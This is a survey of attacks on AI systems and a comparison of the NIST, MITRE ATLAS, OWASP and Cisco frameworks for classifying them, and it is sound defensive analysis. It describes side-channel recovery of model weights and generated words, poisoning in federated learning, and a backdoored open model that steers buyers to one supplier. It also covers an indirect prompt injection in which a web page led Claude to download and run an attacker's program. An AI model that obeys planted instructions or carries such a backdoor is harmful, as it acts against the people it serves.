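*BarraCUDA* (2023) used a GPU's electromagnetic signals to recover a network's weights and biases. In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues extended the method to Tensor Cores, the units in Nvidia's processors that speed up matrix multiplication. At close range, they targeted a network with two layers of 32 filters each. They also detected signals through glass from a GPU 100 cm away that was running a language model, though they call this part exploratory.

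In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) doubt that such results carry over to whole models. They simulated the signals, at first without noise, and counted the traces an attacker would need to make a copy about as accurate as the original. An eight-layer network took 5,000 traces and an 11-layer network took 20,000, while 200,000 were not enough for a 21-layer network. Recovering a key for AES, a standard encryption method, takes fewer than ten traces under the same conditions.

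The difficulty arises partly because the inputs to deeper layers vary less, which makes guesses harder to tell apart. Rounding also hides small differences. In the 16-bit floating-point format, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0078125 apart. If the running sum is 8, adding 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so no measurement of the sum can distinguish the two.

Noise makes the attack much harder. Qaiss and colleagues estimated the noise in the *BarraCUDA* experiments and used it to simulate an attack on a trained network with realistic inputs. With 12.24 million traces, the attack recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly and 1.74% of the second layer's. Stealing an entire modern model this way therefore seems infeasible for now. A partial copy can still be useful, since recovering the early layers reduces the data an attacker needs to train the rest. The result may not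 hold for integer weights, which Qaiss and colleagues left for later work. Small devices often use integer weights, as did the two-layer network that Horvath and colleagues attacked.

The text a device processes may matter more to its user than the model's weights. Alhalawani and colleagues placed a probe on the underside of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while it ran the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. To choose the next token, this model multiplies a vector h, the output of its earlier layers, by a matrix W, which gives a score for each of 128,256 tokens. The signals the probe picks up during this multiplication depend on h.

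The researchers recorded 120,750 traces while the model wrote one of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" or "HIV", and trained a classifier on 70% of them. It identified these words with 97.2% accuracy. Another version of the attack estimated h itself, so it could also rank words absent from its training traces. The right token was among the top 100 in 67% of those cases. The researchers also used the estimates of h to reconstruct the rough meaning of users' prompts.

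The researchers made the attack easier by fixing the processor's speed and having the model write each word in the same position of a two-token reply. Even so, running a model locally doesn't guarantee that medical questions stay private from someone who can get a probe close to the device.

### Vehicles and robots

A car's driving software takes its input from a scene that anyone can alter, so an attacker can mislead it by putting a sticker on a road sign, without access to the car's computer. *3D Guard-Layer* (Kurshan, Xie and Franzon, 2025) also lists jamming, false satellite-navigation signals and false signals to lidar, which measures distance by laser. With a false navigation signal, the model may work correctly and still send the car the wrong way, so training it to resist adversarial inputs wouldn't help. Comparing several sensors might help, because the attacker would have to fool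 all of them consistently.

Attacks that need thousands of queries are impractical against someone else's moving car, and an altered sign has to work from many distances and angles. But an attacker who buys the same model of car can test attacks on it for as long as needed, with much the same access as a phone's owner has to the phone.

The damage can include collisions and injuries. In *Trustworthy Edge AI*, Sen and Dasgupta (2026) note that falsified sensor readings in a factory can mislead the software that predicts when machines need maintenance. There is also little time to react, yet Kurshan and colleagues observe that systems of this kind rely mainly on cloud services for security, which delays the response to an attack. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres each second.

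### Training spread over many parties

In federated learning, a server sends a model to many participants, or clients. Each client trains it on its own data and returns an update, and the server combines the updates into a new model. The aim is to minimise

f(w) = Σ p_k f_k(w), summed over all clients k

Here w denotes the model's parameters, f_k is the loss on client k's data, and p_k is that client's weight in the total. This describes where training runs rather than where the finished model runs, but an attacker can target the training system itself.

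Any client can poison the model by sending a false update, and one person can pose as many clients. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) explains why false updates are hard to filter out. Suppose four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for one parameter, and an attacker sends 6. The average rises to 2, but the median stays at 1, so a server that uses the median ignores the attacker. If the honest clients have very different data, they might send −4, −1, 2 and 7. The attacker's 6 is now within the honest range and moves the median from 0.5 to 2. Many robust methods assume that honest updates lie close together, but clients' data often vary too much for that to be true.

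In federated learning, clients send the server updates instead of their data, but the updates can be almost as revealing. Sen and Dasgupta cite attacks that reconstructed training images and text from such updates. Secure aggregation prevents this by masking the updates so that the server can compute only their combination, but the masking also keeps the server from inspecting individual updates for signs of poisoning.

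In federated learning, each participant has a copy of the full model to steal, because the server sends the combined model back to all of them. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe this step, yet they consider theft of the full model much harder in federated learning because the model is split among the participants. Their argument suits systems that divide a model's layers between a device and a server. Dividing the layers still doesn't keep the inputs secret, since their review includes an attack that reconstructed recognisable images from intermediate results after up to 42 layers.

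Attacks on shared training usually degrade the model or plant a backdoor in it for every participant, or leak the participants' private data.

### Agents connected to outside tools

An AI agent, a language model that can act through other programs, may run in a cloud, on a company server or on a laptop. Tool access is therefore not a location in the same sense as these, but it extends what an attacker can reach. Someone who can't log in to the agent may still influence it through indirect prompt injection, causing damage such as deleted files or stolen database records. The attacker normally can't change the model's weights this way, but seldom needs to change them to cause such damage.

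Smith and Ingram describe a 2023 flaw in LangChain, a framework for connecting language models to data and tools. Its component for mathematical problems passed text to a Python command that executes it as code, so an attacker could run their own code on the host machine. An analyst can record such cases by listing the tools alongside the location, for example "cloud service, with access to e-mail and a terminal".

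### The same classifier in a cloud and on a phone

Suppose a bank uses an image classifier to detect forged identity cards when people open an account through its app. The classifier could run in the bank's cloud service, with the app sending it a photograph, or in the app itself, which would send the bank only the result.

| Attack | Classifier in the cloud | Classifier on the phone |
|---|---|---|
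| Evasion | The forger needs queries or a substitute model | The forger calculates changes from the weights, offline |
| Model extraction | The forger trains a copy on the service's answers | The forger copies the file from the app or from memory |
| Membership inference, model inversion | Only outputs are available | Weights and intermediate values are available |
| Altering the model | Requires a break-in at the cloud service | Requires altering the app |
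| Power or electromagnetic analysis | Requires access to the data centre | Requires a probe and the forger's own phone |
| Poisoning the training data | No difference | No difference |
| Inputs that waste computation | Slow the service for all customers | Drain the forger's own battery |

When a model runs on users' phones instead of a remote server, an attacker who could previously only query it has full access to it for evasion, extraction, membership inference and model inversion. The attacker also no longer has to break in to alter the model or take measurements from the chip it runs on, because they can do both on their own phone.

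Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a study in which a tool called REOM converted 92.6% of 244 compiled phone models back into a form from which an attacker can calculate gradients. White-box evasion attacks then succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for ordinary black-box attacks. But the gap depends on the black-box method. In another study in their review, attackers trained substitute models from inputs and outputs alone and succeeded 66.60% of the time across ten real apps.

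The forger may not need an adversarial image. If the app reports only the result, the forger can modify the app to report "genuine" for every card. A similar attack in the review tampered with the code that prepares images for the model and compromised 81.56% of 320 apps, without any knowledge of the models. The bank could repeat the check in the cloud, but if it used the same classifier there, the forger could use the copy on the phone to design a card that fools both. The incident would then need two location labels, because the phone exposes the weights while the cloud service makes the decision.

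### Location as a proxy for access

Most of the differences in the bank example are differences in access. If an analyst already records what the attacker can read and change, the location may add little. *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (2019) classifies attacks by the attacker's aim and level of access, which ranges from calling a programming interface to probing the inside of a chip. All of these levels occur on edge devices, so an analyst can't tell from the label "edge device" alone which attacks are possible.

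Location can also suggest the wrong level of access. If a cloud service uses a freely downloadable model, attackers know every weight, just as they would if the model ran on their phones. An eavesdropper with a probe next to a Raspberry Pi is close to the device but can't log in to it. When location and access suggest different mechanisms, access is the better guide to which ones will work.

Location is more useful than the attacker's knowledge for planning the response. Suppose two companies use the same downloadable model, one in a cloud service and the other in security cameras. An attacker who finds an input that fools the model has the same knowledge in both cases. The cloud operator can search its logs for the input and replace the model for all customers at once, while the camera maker may never receive the images and must update every device. Sen and Dasgupta note that firmware on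 edge devices may go unpatched for long periods and that the variety of hardware complicates updates.

The case for using location to predict physical harm is weaker, because harm depends more on what the model's output controls than on where the model runs. A misread sign is more dangerous in a car than in a photo-sorting service, but a cloud model that controls a factory robot can also injure people, and a model on a doorbell camera probably won't.

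Even where location is only a proxy for the attacker's access, it is useful early in an incident. The owner of a system usually knows where it runs when an attack is discovered, but finding out what the attacker could read or change may take weeks. Until then, responders can estimate the attacker's access from the location and correct the estimate as evidence comes in.

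## How published frameworks combine the axes

People who have identified an attack's target, mechanism and deployment location will usually want to look it up in a shared catalogue, to find countermeasures or to report it in terms that others use. The Berkeley taxonomy of 2006 crossed its three axes, giving a cell for every combination. The large catalogues that organisations maintain today are structured differently. NIST's is a tree, MITRE's ATLAS is a sequence of attacker steps, and the OWASP AI Exchange has a table that sets assets against points of attack.

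An example helps to compare the frameworks. A company wants to run its document chatbot on its own servers, so it downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are publicly available. The copy it picks comes from an attacker who fine-tuned the original to recommend a certain supplier whenever a question mentions pumps. The entry component and the affected component are both the algorithm, the mechanism is "changing what is learned", the deployment location is the company's own servers, and the point of attack is the supply chain.

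Researchers from Mithril Security demonstrated much of this. According to PromptRiskDB's *PoisonGPT*, an unofficial copy of a case in MITRE's collection, they changed an open language model to return a false fact and uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models.

### NIST: five axes and a tree

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a talk on the same work, Vassilev (2025) names four dimensions instead of five because he treats the learning method and the stage as one. Neither version has an axis for deployment location or the component attacked.

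The index at the front of the NIST document gives each attack an identifier, but its headings use only two of the five axes: the type of system (predictive, such as a classifier, or generative) and, mostly, the attacker's goal. Knowledge and capabilities appear only in the names of some entries. For example, "black-box evasion" describes what the attacker knows, and "clean-label poisoning" means that the attacker can't change the labels of the training examples. The index also lists plain "evasion", so a black-box evasion attack fits two entries.

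| Heading | Entries for predictive AI | Entries for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability violations | 4 | 3 |
| Integrity violations | 7 | 6 |
| Privacy compromises | 4 | 9 |
| Misuse violations | no such heading | 1 |
| Supply chain attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Total places | 16 | 20 |
| Distinct identifiers | 15 | 13 |

The table's counts come from the index as NIST printed it and may change slightly. Since 3 June 2025, NIST's web page for the document by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on page x, which contains the whole predictive list and the start of the generative one.

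The generative half lists 13 attack identifiers a total of 20 times under its five headings. Prompt injection appears under four headings, indirect prompt injection under three, and data poisoning and backdoor poisoning under two each. The other nine attacks appear once each.

### Why the tree repeats itself

In a taxonomy arranged as a tree, an attack type that fits several branches has to be listed under each one. The index sorts attacks by goal first and then by type, so prompt injection appears under every heading except supply chain.

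Changing the order of the questions would only move the repetition. If the index listed attacks first and goals beneath them, prompt injection would appear once, but "privacy" would appear nine times. A tree must contain all 20 pairs of attack and heading in either order.

The identifiers have the same problem. Each begins with the number of a heading, so the number of NISTAML.018 (prompt injection) places it under .01, availability. Of the 36 listings in the two lists, 8 are under a heading other than the one in the attack's number. This doesn't matter to a person citing the entry, but a program that inferred the goal from the number would file a privacy attack under availability.

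"Model poisoning" has three identifiers in the predictive list: .011 under availability, .026 under integrity and .051 under supply chain. Data poisoning, however, has the same identifier, .013, under both of its headings in the generative list. Some identifiers therefore cover an attack whatever its goal, while others cover it only when it has a particular goal or route. Anyone counting reported attacks by identifier would first have to merge the three entries for model poisoning.

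The index also puts supply chain attacks on the same level as availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, although those four describe what the attacker violates and the supply chain is a route by which the attacker gets in. Cisco, two of whose employees helped write the NIST document, explains that its taxonomy diagrams omit supply chain attacks because these "are not a violation specific to a model".

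The poisoned chatbot model fits two entries. The obvious one is NISTAML.051, model poisoning under supply chain attacks. That label shows how the model reached the company but not whether the attacker wanted false answers, stolen data or a broken service. "Backdoor poisoning" under integrity also fits, because the recommendation appears only when a question mentions pumps. An analyst who wants to record both the route and the goal needs both entries.

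A tree can also omit an attack from a branch where it belongs. Although a chatbot that writes long answers is an obvious target for energy-latency attacks, which waste computation, these attacks appear only in the predictive list, so a reader who starts with "generative" won't find them. The relevant parts of both lists are on page x, so the correction may affect this omission too.

### MITRE ATLAS: a sequence of steps

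*ATLAS* (2026), from the US research non-profit MITRE, catalogues the steps of an attack instead of whole attacks. Release 2026.07 has 16 tactics. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one step, such as getting into the system or avoiding detection. Each tactic has techniques, which are ways of achieving it.

Fourteen of the tactics in MITRE's ATLAS framework correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. Access ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the physical place where its data are collected. Staging covers preparation, such as training a substitute model, poisoning the target model or crafting inputs to fool it. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of that work offline, where it is hard to counter.

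In this scheme the poisoned model is a path through the catalogue:

1. The attacker downloads an open model (Resource Development).
2. They fine-tune it to plant the backdoor (AI Attack Staging).
3. They upload the altered copy to a public repository (Resource Development again).
4. The company downloads and installs it (Initial Access).
5. The chatbot steers buyers to the attacker's supplier (Impact).

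The third and fourth steps have their own techniques. MITRE D3FEND's *Publish Poisoned Models*, which reprints the ATLAS definition, covers both new models and altered versions of existing ones, and adds that such a model may reach a victim through supply chain compromise. PromptRiskDB's *Publish Poisoned Models* places the technique under Resource Development. That tactic appears both before and after staging, so the order of the tactics is only a rough guide to the order of events. Howard and Longstaff's 1998 scheme was stricter, requiring every attack to go from tool to result in the same order.

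Recording an attack as a path avoids the choice between route and result that NIST's index requires, because a path lists them as separate steps. If a second attacker published a model that leaked data instead, the path would be the same up to the fourth step and different at the end. A defender could see that one check on downloaded models might stop both attacks. However, a path takes longer to describe and requires more evidence. A company that has just found the backdoor knows the last two steps but may never learn how the attacker carried out the second step.

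MITRE D3FEND uses the target axis within a single technique, *AI Supply Chain Compromise*, in which the attacker may compromise hardware, data and its annotations, the software stack or the model itself. This list is close to the division into data, algorithm and platform, but it applies only to supply chain attacks.

However, the label for a compromised model covers more than one mechanism. MITRE D3FEND's *Model* defines it to include both traditional malware in a saved model file and "adversarial AI techniques". The two need different checks. Vassilev's talk recommends scanning downloaded models before use, but calls the weights by themselves "meaningless to scan", because the numbers don't show how the model will behave. A scanner may therefore find a malicious program in the file but is unlikely to find the rule about pumps. In ATLAS, the next step is Execution if hidden code runs and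 Impact if the model merely gives bad advice.

The same mechanism can also fall under different tactics, depending on what the target model is used for. An altered input that fools a malware detector counts as Defense Evasion, because MITRE's description of that tactic includes fooling AI-based security software. A similar input that fools a photo-sorting program would need another tactic, presumably Impact.

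Each technique has a "platforms" field. In the entries for the early techniques, its values are "Enterprise", "Predictive AI", "Generative AI" and "Agentic AI", so it mostly records the type of system rather than the deployment location. MITRE does mention location in its description of Initial Access, where the target may be a network, a mobile device or an edge device, and the AI may run locally or in the cloud. But this is explanatory text, so readers can't filter techniques by it.

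### The OWASP AI Exchange: assets against points of attack

OWASP also runs the AI Exchange, a guide of more than 300 pages that is separate from its Top 10 list. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* contains an "AI security matrix" with three columns. The first gives the asset and the property at stake, the second the attack surface together with the life-cycle stage, and the third the threat. The matrix is a list of 18 threats, but it can be rearranged as a grid that shows how many threats there are for each combination:

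| Asset and property | Using the model | Breaking into the running model | Development environment | Supply chain | Any IT at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour, integrity | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Training data, confidentiality | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model, confidentiality | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model behaviour, availability | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input data, confidentiality | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
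| Any asset, any property | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

No threat appears twice in the matrix, for two reasons. The threat names already include the route, so poisoning a model at run time, in the development environment and through the supply chain are three separate threats. The matrix also records only the immediate damage and leaves later damage to a separate analysis. Indirect prompt injection therefore appears once, as an attack on the integrity of the model's behaviour. If the brochure with hidden instructions makes a chatbot leak confidential figures, the leak counts as a further impact, and whether it can happen depends on whether the system can reach sensitive data and send it out. NIST's index has an entry for the same attack under privacy, so an analyst comparing the two has to know that the matrix leaves out later damage.

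The poisoned chatbot model fits the row "supply-chain model poisoning", which records the model as the asset, integrity as the property and the supply chain as the point of attack. This label is barely longer than NIST's but includes more of the classification.

Some of the zeros are gaps in the matrix. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes made a spam filter unusable by poisoning its training mail, so it was an attack on availability during development. The OWASP AI Exchange's definition of availability covers this attack, since it counts a model as unavailable if its misbehavior disrupts normal operations. But the availability row lists only exhausting the model's resources through use, so an analyst would have to file the SpamBayes attack under data poisoning, in the integrity row.

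The matrix has other minor flaws. It assigns "generic development-environment and supply-chain threats", one of the three threats in the bottom row, to run time, apparently by mistake. Elsewhere, the guide warns against tampering with "augmentation data", meaning retrieved documents, system prompts and other text that a system adds to the model's input. That threat has no row in the matrix, so an attack in which an outsider breaks into the database and alters a document has no exact place either.

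An attack with several steps can span more than one row of the matrix. In the guide's example, an attacker steals a model from a development environment, uses it to design a misleading input, and sends that input to the deployed system. This would be one path in ATLAS, but in the matrix it is a theft followed by an evasion.

The guide has no column for location, but its procedure for selecting threats includes two closely related questions. One is who trains the model. If a supplier does, the company should consider supply chain poisoning, choose a trustworthy supplier and verify that the model is authentic. The other is who runs the model. If the company does, it must also guard against an intruder who alters the installed copy. The guide advises recording these responsibilities for each component, since one product may combine a hosted language model with a classifier on the company's own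 servers.

A supplier trains the poisoned chatbot and the company runs it, so replacing the model is the job of the company's staff. Asking who trains a model and who runs it is less useful for phones. A bank supplies the classifier in its app, but the customer's phone runs it, and the customer may be the attacker.

### Cisco's attempt at a single framework

Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that existing frameworks each cover only part of the field. Their framework, which Cisco published in December 2025, is meant to bring this material together. It has four levels: objectives are the attacker's goals, techniques are methods, subtechniques are detailed versions of those methods, and procedures are the specific instructions and tools. The first release has 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. It does not count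 procedures because there are too many and they change too fast. The framework also lists 25 categories of harmful content, which cover cases where a model produces something dangerous, whether or not anyone attacked it.

Like NIST's index, this is a tree headed by goals, but it lists each technique under only one objective instead of repeating it. The technique's number shows which objective it belongs to. Direct prompt injection, for example, is AITech-1.1, the first technique under "goal hijacking". Chang and colleagues concede that a technique often serves several objectives or is only an intermediate step. Listing each technique once makes the tree tidier than NIST's, but someone who looks for prompt injection under another objective may not find it.

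The objectives also may not all be goals. "Communication compromise" means intercepting, altering or impersonating messages between a system and its users. Most attackers do this to get something else, such as a password or a payment, so this objective describes a means, much as "supply chain" describes a route in NIST's index.

In a table, Chang and colleagues compare their Cisco framework with MITRE ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy, OWASP and industry guidance on seven points, including content safety, lifecycle coverage and multi-agent systems. Cisco's framework gets "Yes" on all seven, while the other four get three "Yes" ratings in total. Chang and colleagues call this "our assessment", and the criteria favour their framework because four of its five design principles are among the points of comparison.

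At least one rating looks harsh. ATLAS gets a "No" in the table for multiple agents and tools, but a month earlier MITRE had described AI agents as valuable targets for attackers moving through a network. The OWASP column seems to refer to OWASP's Top 10 lists, which the report discusses, and not to the AI Exchange. None of the seven points covers whether a framework records where the system runs.

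Cisco has a separate taxonomy of supply chain threats for attacks like the poisoned model, and Chang and colleagues give attacks on model repositories as an example of what their framework covers. Treating the supply chain separately avoids listing it among the goals, but an analyst who also wants to record the attacker's goal must then use two parts of the framework to classify one attack.

### What each label keeps

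The table shows how much of the poisoned-model example survives in each framework.

| Framework | Where the attack goes | Target | Mechanism | Deployment location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Supply chain attacks, model poisoning | In the entry's name | Poisoning, but not whether there is a backdoor | Not recorded |
| MITRE | A path from Resource Development to Impact | In the supply chain step | In the staging step | Not recorded |
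| OWASP AI Exchange | Model integrity, supply chain, model poisoning | As the asset | In the threat's name | Only through the question of who runs the model |
| Chang and colleagues | Supply chain taxonomy | Model repositories | Left to the individual technique | No level for it |

All four frameworks record that the attack came through the supply chain, so in this example they agree most on the point of attack. They differ on the mechanism and mostly leave out the deployment location. If the company had put the same model into a phone app, the attack would have the same labels in NIST's index, ATLAS and the OWASP matrix, although the model would be harder to replace.

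### The case for trees and sequences

The designers had practical reasons for not building a full grid. NIST said in its announcement that the index would help people define and find attacks precisely and communicate consistently. Cisco adds that the index makes the taxonomy easier to refer to in other documents. Vassilev hopes that companies will build products that check compliance against it and that NIST can later offer it through a programming interface.

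All of this requires short, fixed names. A contract can more easily require tests against NISTAML.018 than against "data → algorithm, instructions hidden in content, cloud service, confidentiality", since two analysts might disagree about any of the four labels. A tree is also quick to search. After choosing the system type and heading in NIST's index, a reader has at most nine entries left to check.

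Each axis added to a tree multiplies its branches, which may be why NIST's index uses only two. Vassilev's talk distinguishes two stages (training and deployment) and three levels of knowledge. With three goals for predictive systems and four for generative ones, a tree using these axes would have 7 × 2 × 3 = 42 branches. The talk also names four attacker capabilities, which can combine in 16 ways. Including them would raise the total to 672 branches, most of which would be empty or duplicate neighbouring branches.

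A grid has the same problem. Crossing the five generative headings with the 13 identifiers gives 65 cells, 45 of them empty. Adding five deployment locations would turn the 20 filled cells into 100 to check, even though the location would often make no difference for attacks such as poisoning the training data.

Upkeep matters because the field changes quickly. NIST (2025) plans to update its document every year. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now publishes a new version of ATLAS every month. They also report that a project with 16 companies helped to develop or update more than 45 techniques and subtechniques and more than 20 case studies. Adding a technique to ATLAS requires a definition and a tactic, while adding a mechanism to a grid creates a new row, and somebody has to decide whether each combination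 in it is possible, merely unobserved or not worth recording.

This is a good argument against printing a grid, but a weaker one against using several axes. A database can store one label per axis for each known attack and needs no entry for combinations nobody has seen. Empty cells can also be informative, as the missing availability threats in the OWASP matrix show.

ATLAS has begun to combine axes by adding tags to its techniques. Besides its tactic, a technique has a system type and a maturity rating of "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized". Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter that lets users separate emerging threats from mature ones, and a knowledge graph for querying the collection. Users still navigate mainly by the sequence of tactics and use the tags to narrow the results. MITRE could add deployment location as another tag without reorganizing the techniques, but someone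 would have to assign it to every technique. "Any" would be the only sensible value for a technique such as searching academic journals for details of a company's models.

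## From class to damage: connecting attacks to their impact

To learn what harm an attack will cause, and to whom, a defender has to trace its effects beyond the AI system to the people and organisations that depend on it. Knowing the attack's target, mechanism and deployment location isn't enough.

### The impact vector

An impact vector describes this route in four steps: the entry component, the affected component, the violated property (confidentiality, integrity or availability), and the resulting loss to a person or organisation, such as a payment to the wrong account. The first two steps are the same as on the target axis.

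The fourth step should be to identify who bears the loss, because it may not be the system's owner. In prompt stealing, for example, the attacker starts with a picture that somebody made with an image generator and works out the prompt behind it. *Securing AI Systems* explains that the attacker wants the prompt because people sell good prompts on online marketplaces. Whoever wrote the prompt loses sales, while the owner of the image generator may lose nothing.

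One attack can lead to several losses. *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), a white paper by Hub France IA and the French cybersecurity centre Campus Cyber, describes a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. He targeted an experimental tool that let Anthropic's model Claude operate a computer. He had Claude visit a web page with instructions to download and run a file called "Support Tool". Claude did so, and the program connected the computer to a server that Rehberger controlled.

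The entry component was data, namely the text of the web page. A real attacker could have continued in several ways:

| What the attacker does next | Affected component | Violated property | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies customer files | Data | Confidentiality | Customers lose privacy, and the company may have to pay a fine |
| Changes a supplier's bank details | Data | Integrity | The company pays the attacker |
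| Disables the computer | Platform | Availability | Staff cannot work |

The mechanism is indirect prompt injection in all three rows.

### Direct and later damage

Direct damage is the violation at the affected component. Later damage is everything that follows from it, including the effects of the victim's response. Hub France IA similarly separates the impact on the AI system, which it scores, from the strategic consequences for the organisation, which it classes as operational, financial, legal or reputational.

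Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows why an attack's direct damage should be recorded separately from the effects of the response to it. In 2016, Twitter users bombarded Tay with racist messages, and Tay, which learned from its conversations, began to post similar messages itself. Hub France IA rates the impact on integrity as high and marks availability "not applicable". That rating is defensible even though users lost the service when Microsoft took Tay offline within 24 hours, because the attackers changed what Tay wrote and the shutdown was Microsoft's decision. An analyst who recorded the shutdown as direct damage might look for an attack that overloads servers.

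The later damage from an attack can also be another attack, as when evasion follows model theft. *Securing AI Systems* marks such connections with dashed arrows in its diagram of attacks and impacts.

Some direct damage is much easier to undo than the rest. For a poisoned chatbot like Tay, Hub France IA recommends restoring an earlier version of the model, which it rates as simple and highly effective. It proposes no remedy for model extraction or model inversion, presumably because the attacker keeps what they have learned.

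### The Japanese table of attacks and impacts

*Securing AI Systems* lists eleven attack types and, separately, eleven impacts, such as model leakage, safeguard bypass and computational waste. A table links attack types to impacts and contains 22 of the 121 possible pairs. The links come from published research, so a link generally means that somebody has described or demonstrated the effect.

The guide extends a shorter document. The second edition of that document, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), lists 12 attack types and 15 impacts and links 34 of the 180 possible attack-impact pairs. It also groups the attacks by what they mainly target: training, the model, its inputs or its outputs.

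| Attack type | Impacts in the 2025 guide | Impacts in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 6 | 9 |
| Rowhammer (2026: side-channel attacks) | 2 | 5 |
| Model poisoning | 3 | 4 |
| Data poisoning | 2 | 3 |
| Evasion | 2 | 3 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning (2026: post-training manipulation) | 2 | 2 |
| Gathering information about training data (2026: also about reference documents) | 1 | 2 |
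| Prompt stealing | 1 | 2 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 |
| Energy-latency attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Code injection | 1 | 1 |
| Knowledge poisoning (false content in documents the model consults) | not listed | 1 |
| Total | 22 | 34 |

Prompt injection accounts for about 27% of the links in both versions. In 2026 it was newly linked to leaked training data, model malfunction and unintended refusal. Unintended refusal occurs when text planted in a reference document makes a model turn down legitimate requests.

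The table also shows which impacts the most attack types can cause. In the 2025 guide, four attack types lead to leaked training data and three to model malfunction, while no other impact has more than two. In the 2026 edition, six attack types lead to each of these two impacts. Three lead to leaked inputs, seven other impacts have two each, and the remaining five have one each.

The rise from 22 links to 34 doesn't show that attacks have become more dangerous, because the new edition covers more research and some of its categories are broader. "Side-channel attacks", for example, include spying on a processor's cache as well as Rowhammer. The number of links is also a poor measure of severity. Code injection is linked only to system compromise, but the Japan AI Safety Institute notes that this can lead to any other kind of attack and can also harm confidentiality and availability.

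Suppose a hospital discovers that patient records have leaked from its diagnostic model. Under the 2026 edition, it has six types of attack to consider:

- An outsider may have inferred the records from the model's outputs.
- Someone may have altered the training program so that the model memorised too much.
- Someone may have added training data that made the other records easier to infer.
- Further training may have brought back information that the developers had suppressed.
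- An attacker may have observed the computer's memory while sending the model many queries.
- A user may have written a prompt that made the model reveal training data.

Each calls for a different response. *Securing AI Systems* suggests code audits against tampering with the training program, checks on new data against poisoning, and restricted access to fine-tuning functions. It also suggests giving less detailed answers to hinder inference from outputs. The hospital therefore can't choose a repair from the loss alone, but it can use the table to find causes to investigate. *Securing AI Systems* includes a reverse-lookup version for this purpose.

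Both versions of the list deliberately leave out ordinary break-ins, such as the Japan AI Safety Institute's example of an intruder who steals a model through a flaw in a network device. For a leaked model, the table lists only model extraction and side-channel attacks, even though the thief may have used a stolen password. Responders therefore need to include ordinary intrusion among the possible causes of every leak.

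The table also stops at the third step of the impact vector. The Japan AI Safety Institute mentions violations of patients' privacy and traffic accidents caused by automated driving in its introduction, but the table has no column for such losses.

### The French scores for impact and ease

Hub France IA organises attacks as a tree, first by stage of the system's life cycle, then by family of attack, and then by individual attack. It uses the OECD's seven stages, which run from planning to decommissioning, so a project team can look up the threats to its current stage. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned, also starts with life-cycle phases. It uses four, and assesses how attackers could exploit each vulnerability and with what impact.

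In the French tree, some attacks appear at several stages. For example, attacks on the retrieval store of a RAG system come up both when developers build the model and when the system is in operation. Impact is not a level of the tree. Hub France IA instead gives each attack two scores:

Impact = (availability + integrity + confidentiality + reliability) / 4

Technical ease = (time + resources + expertise + knowledge + access) / 5

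The scorer rates each criterion from 1 to 3, then rounds the average to 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high), with 1.5 and 2.5 rounded up. If a criterion does not apply, the scorer leaves it out of the average. Hub France IA added reliability to the three classical properties. Reliability measures how far an attack diverts the system from its purpose or makes its results wrong.

A higher rating for technical ease means an easier attack. An attack gets 3 for time if it takes at most a day and 1 if it takes weeks or months. It gets 3 for access if the general public can carry it out and 1 if it requires administrator rights.

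The table lists ten attacks with the labels Hub France IA gives them and the averages that follow from its individual ratings.

| Attack | Impact | Technical ease |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a retrieval store | 2.50, high | 2.6, high |
| Jailbreak | 2.25, high | 2.8, high |
| Poisoning a chatbot through its conversations (Tay) | 2.50, medium | 2.6, high |
| Poisoned training data | 3.00, high | 2.4, medium |
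| System prompt extraction | 3.00, high | 2.4, medium |
| Backdoor poisoning | 2.67, high | 2.4, medium |
| Model extraction | 3.00, high | 2.0, medium |
| Model inversion | 3.00, high | 2.0, medium |
| Evasion | 3.00, high | 1.8, medium |
| Membership inference | 2.00, medium | 1.8, medium |

The attack on a retrieval store and the jailbreak rank highest by these labels, with "high" on both scores. Membership inference ranks lowest because it is the only attack with "medium" on both. But two impact labels don't follow the rounding rule. The jailbreak's 2.25 should be "medium", and Tay's 2.50 should be "high".

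The jailbreak's score also reveals a problem with the scale. Hub France IA gives it a 1 for availability, which is defined as meaning that the attack does not appear to affect availability. This is hard to tell apart from "not applicable", yet a 1 lowers the average and "not applicable" doesn't. Without the 1, the jailbreak would score 2.67, which would justify its "high" rating. Model extraction, by contrast, scores 3.00 because three of its four criteria are marked "not applicable". With a 1 for each of them, it would score 1.50, or medium.

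Averaging can also lower an attack's score because it does an additional kind of damage. Backdoor poisoning gets the same ratings for integrity and reliability as ordinary data poisoning, plus a 2 for availability, which brings its average down. Using the highest rating instead would prevent this, but nine of the ten attacks would then have the same impact score.

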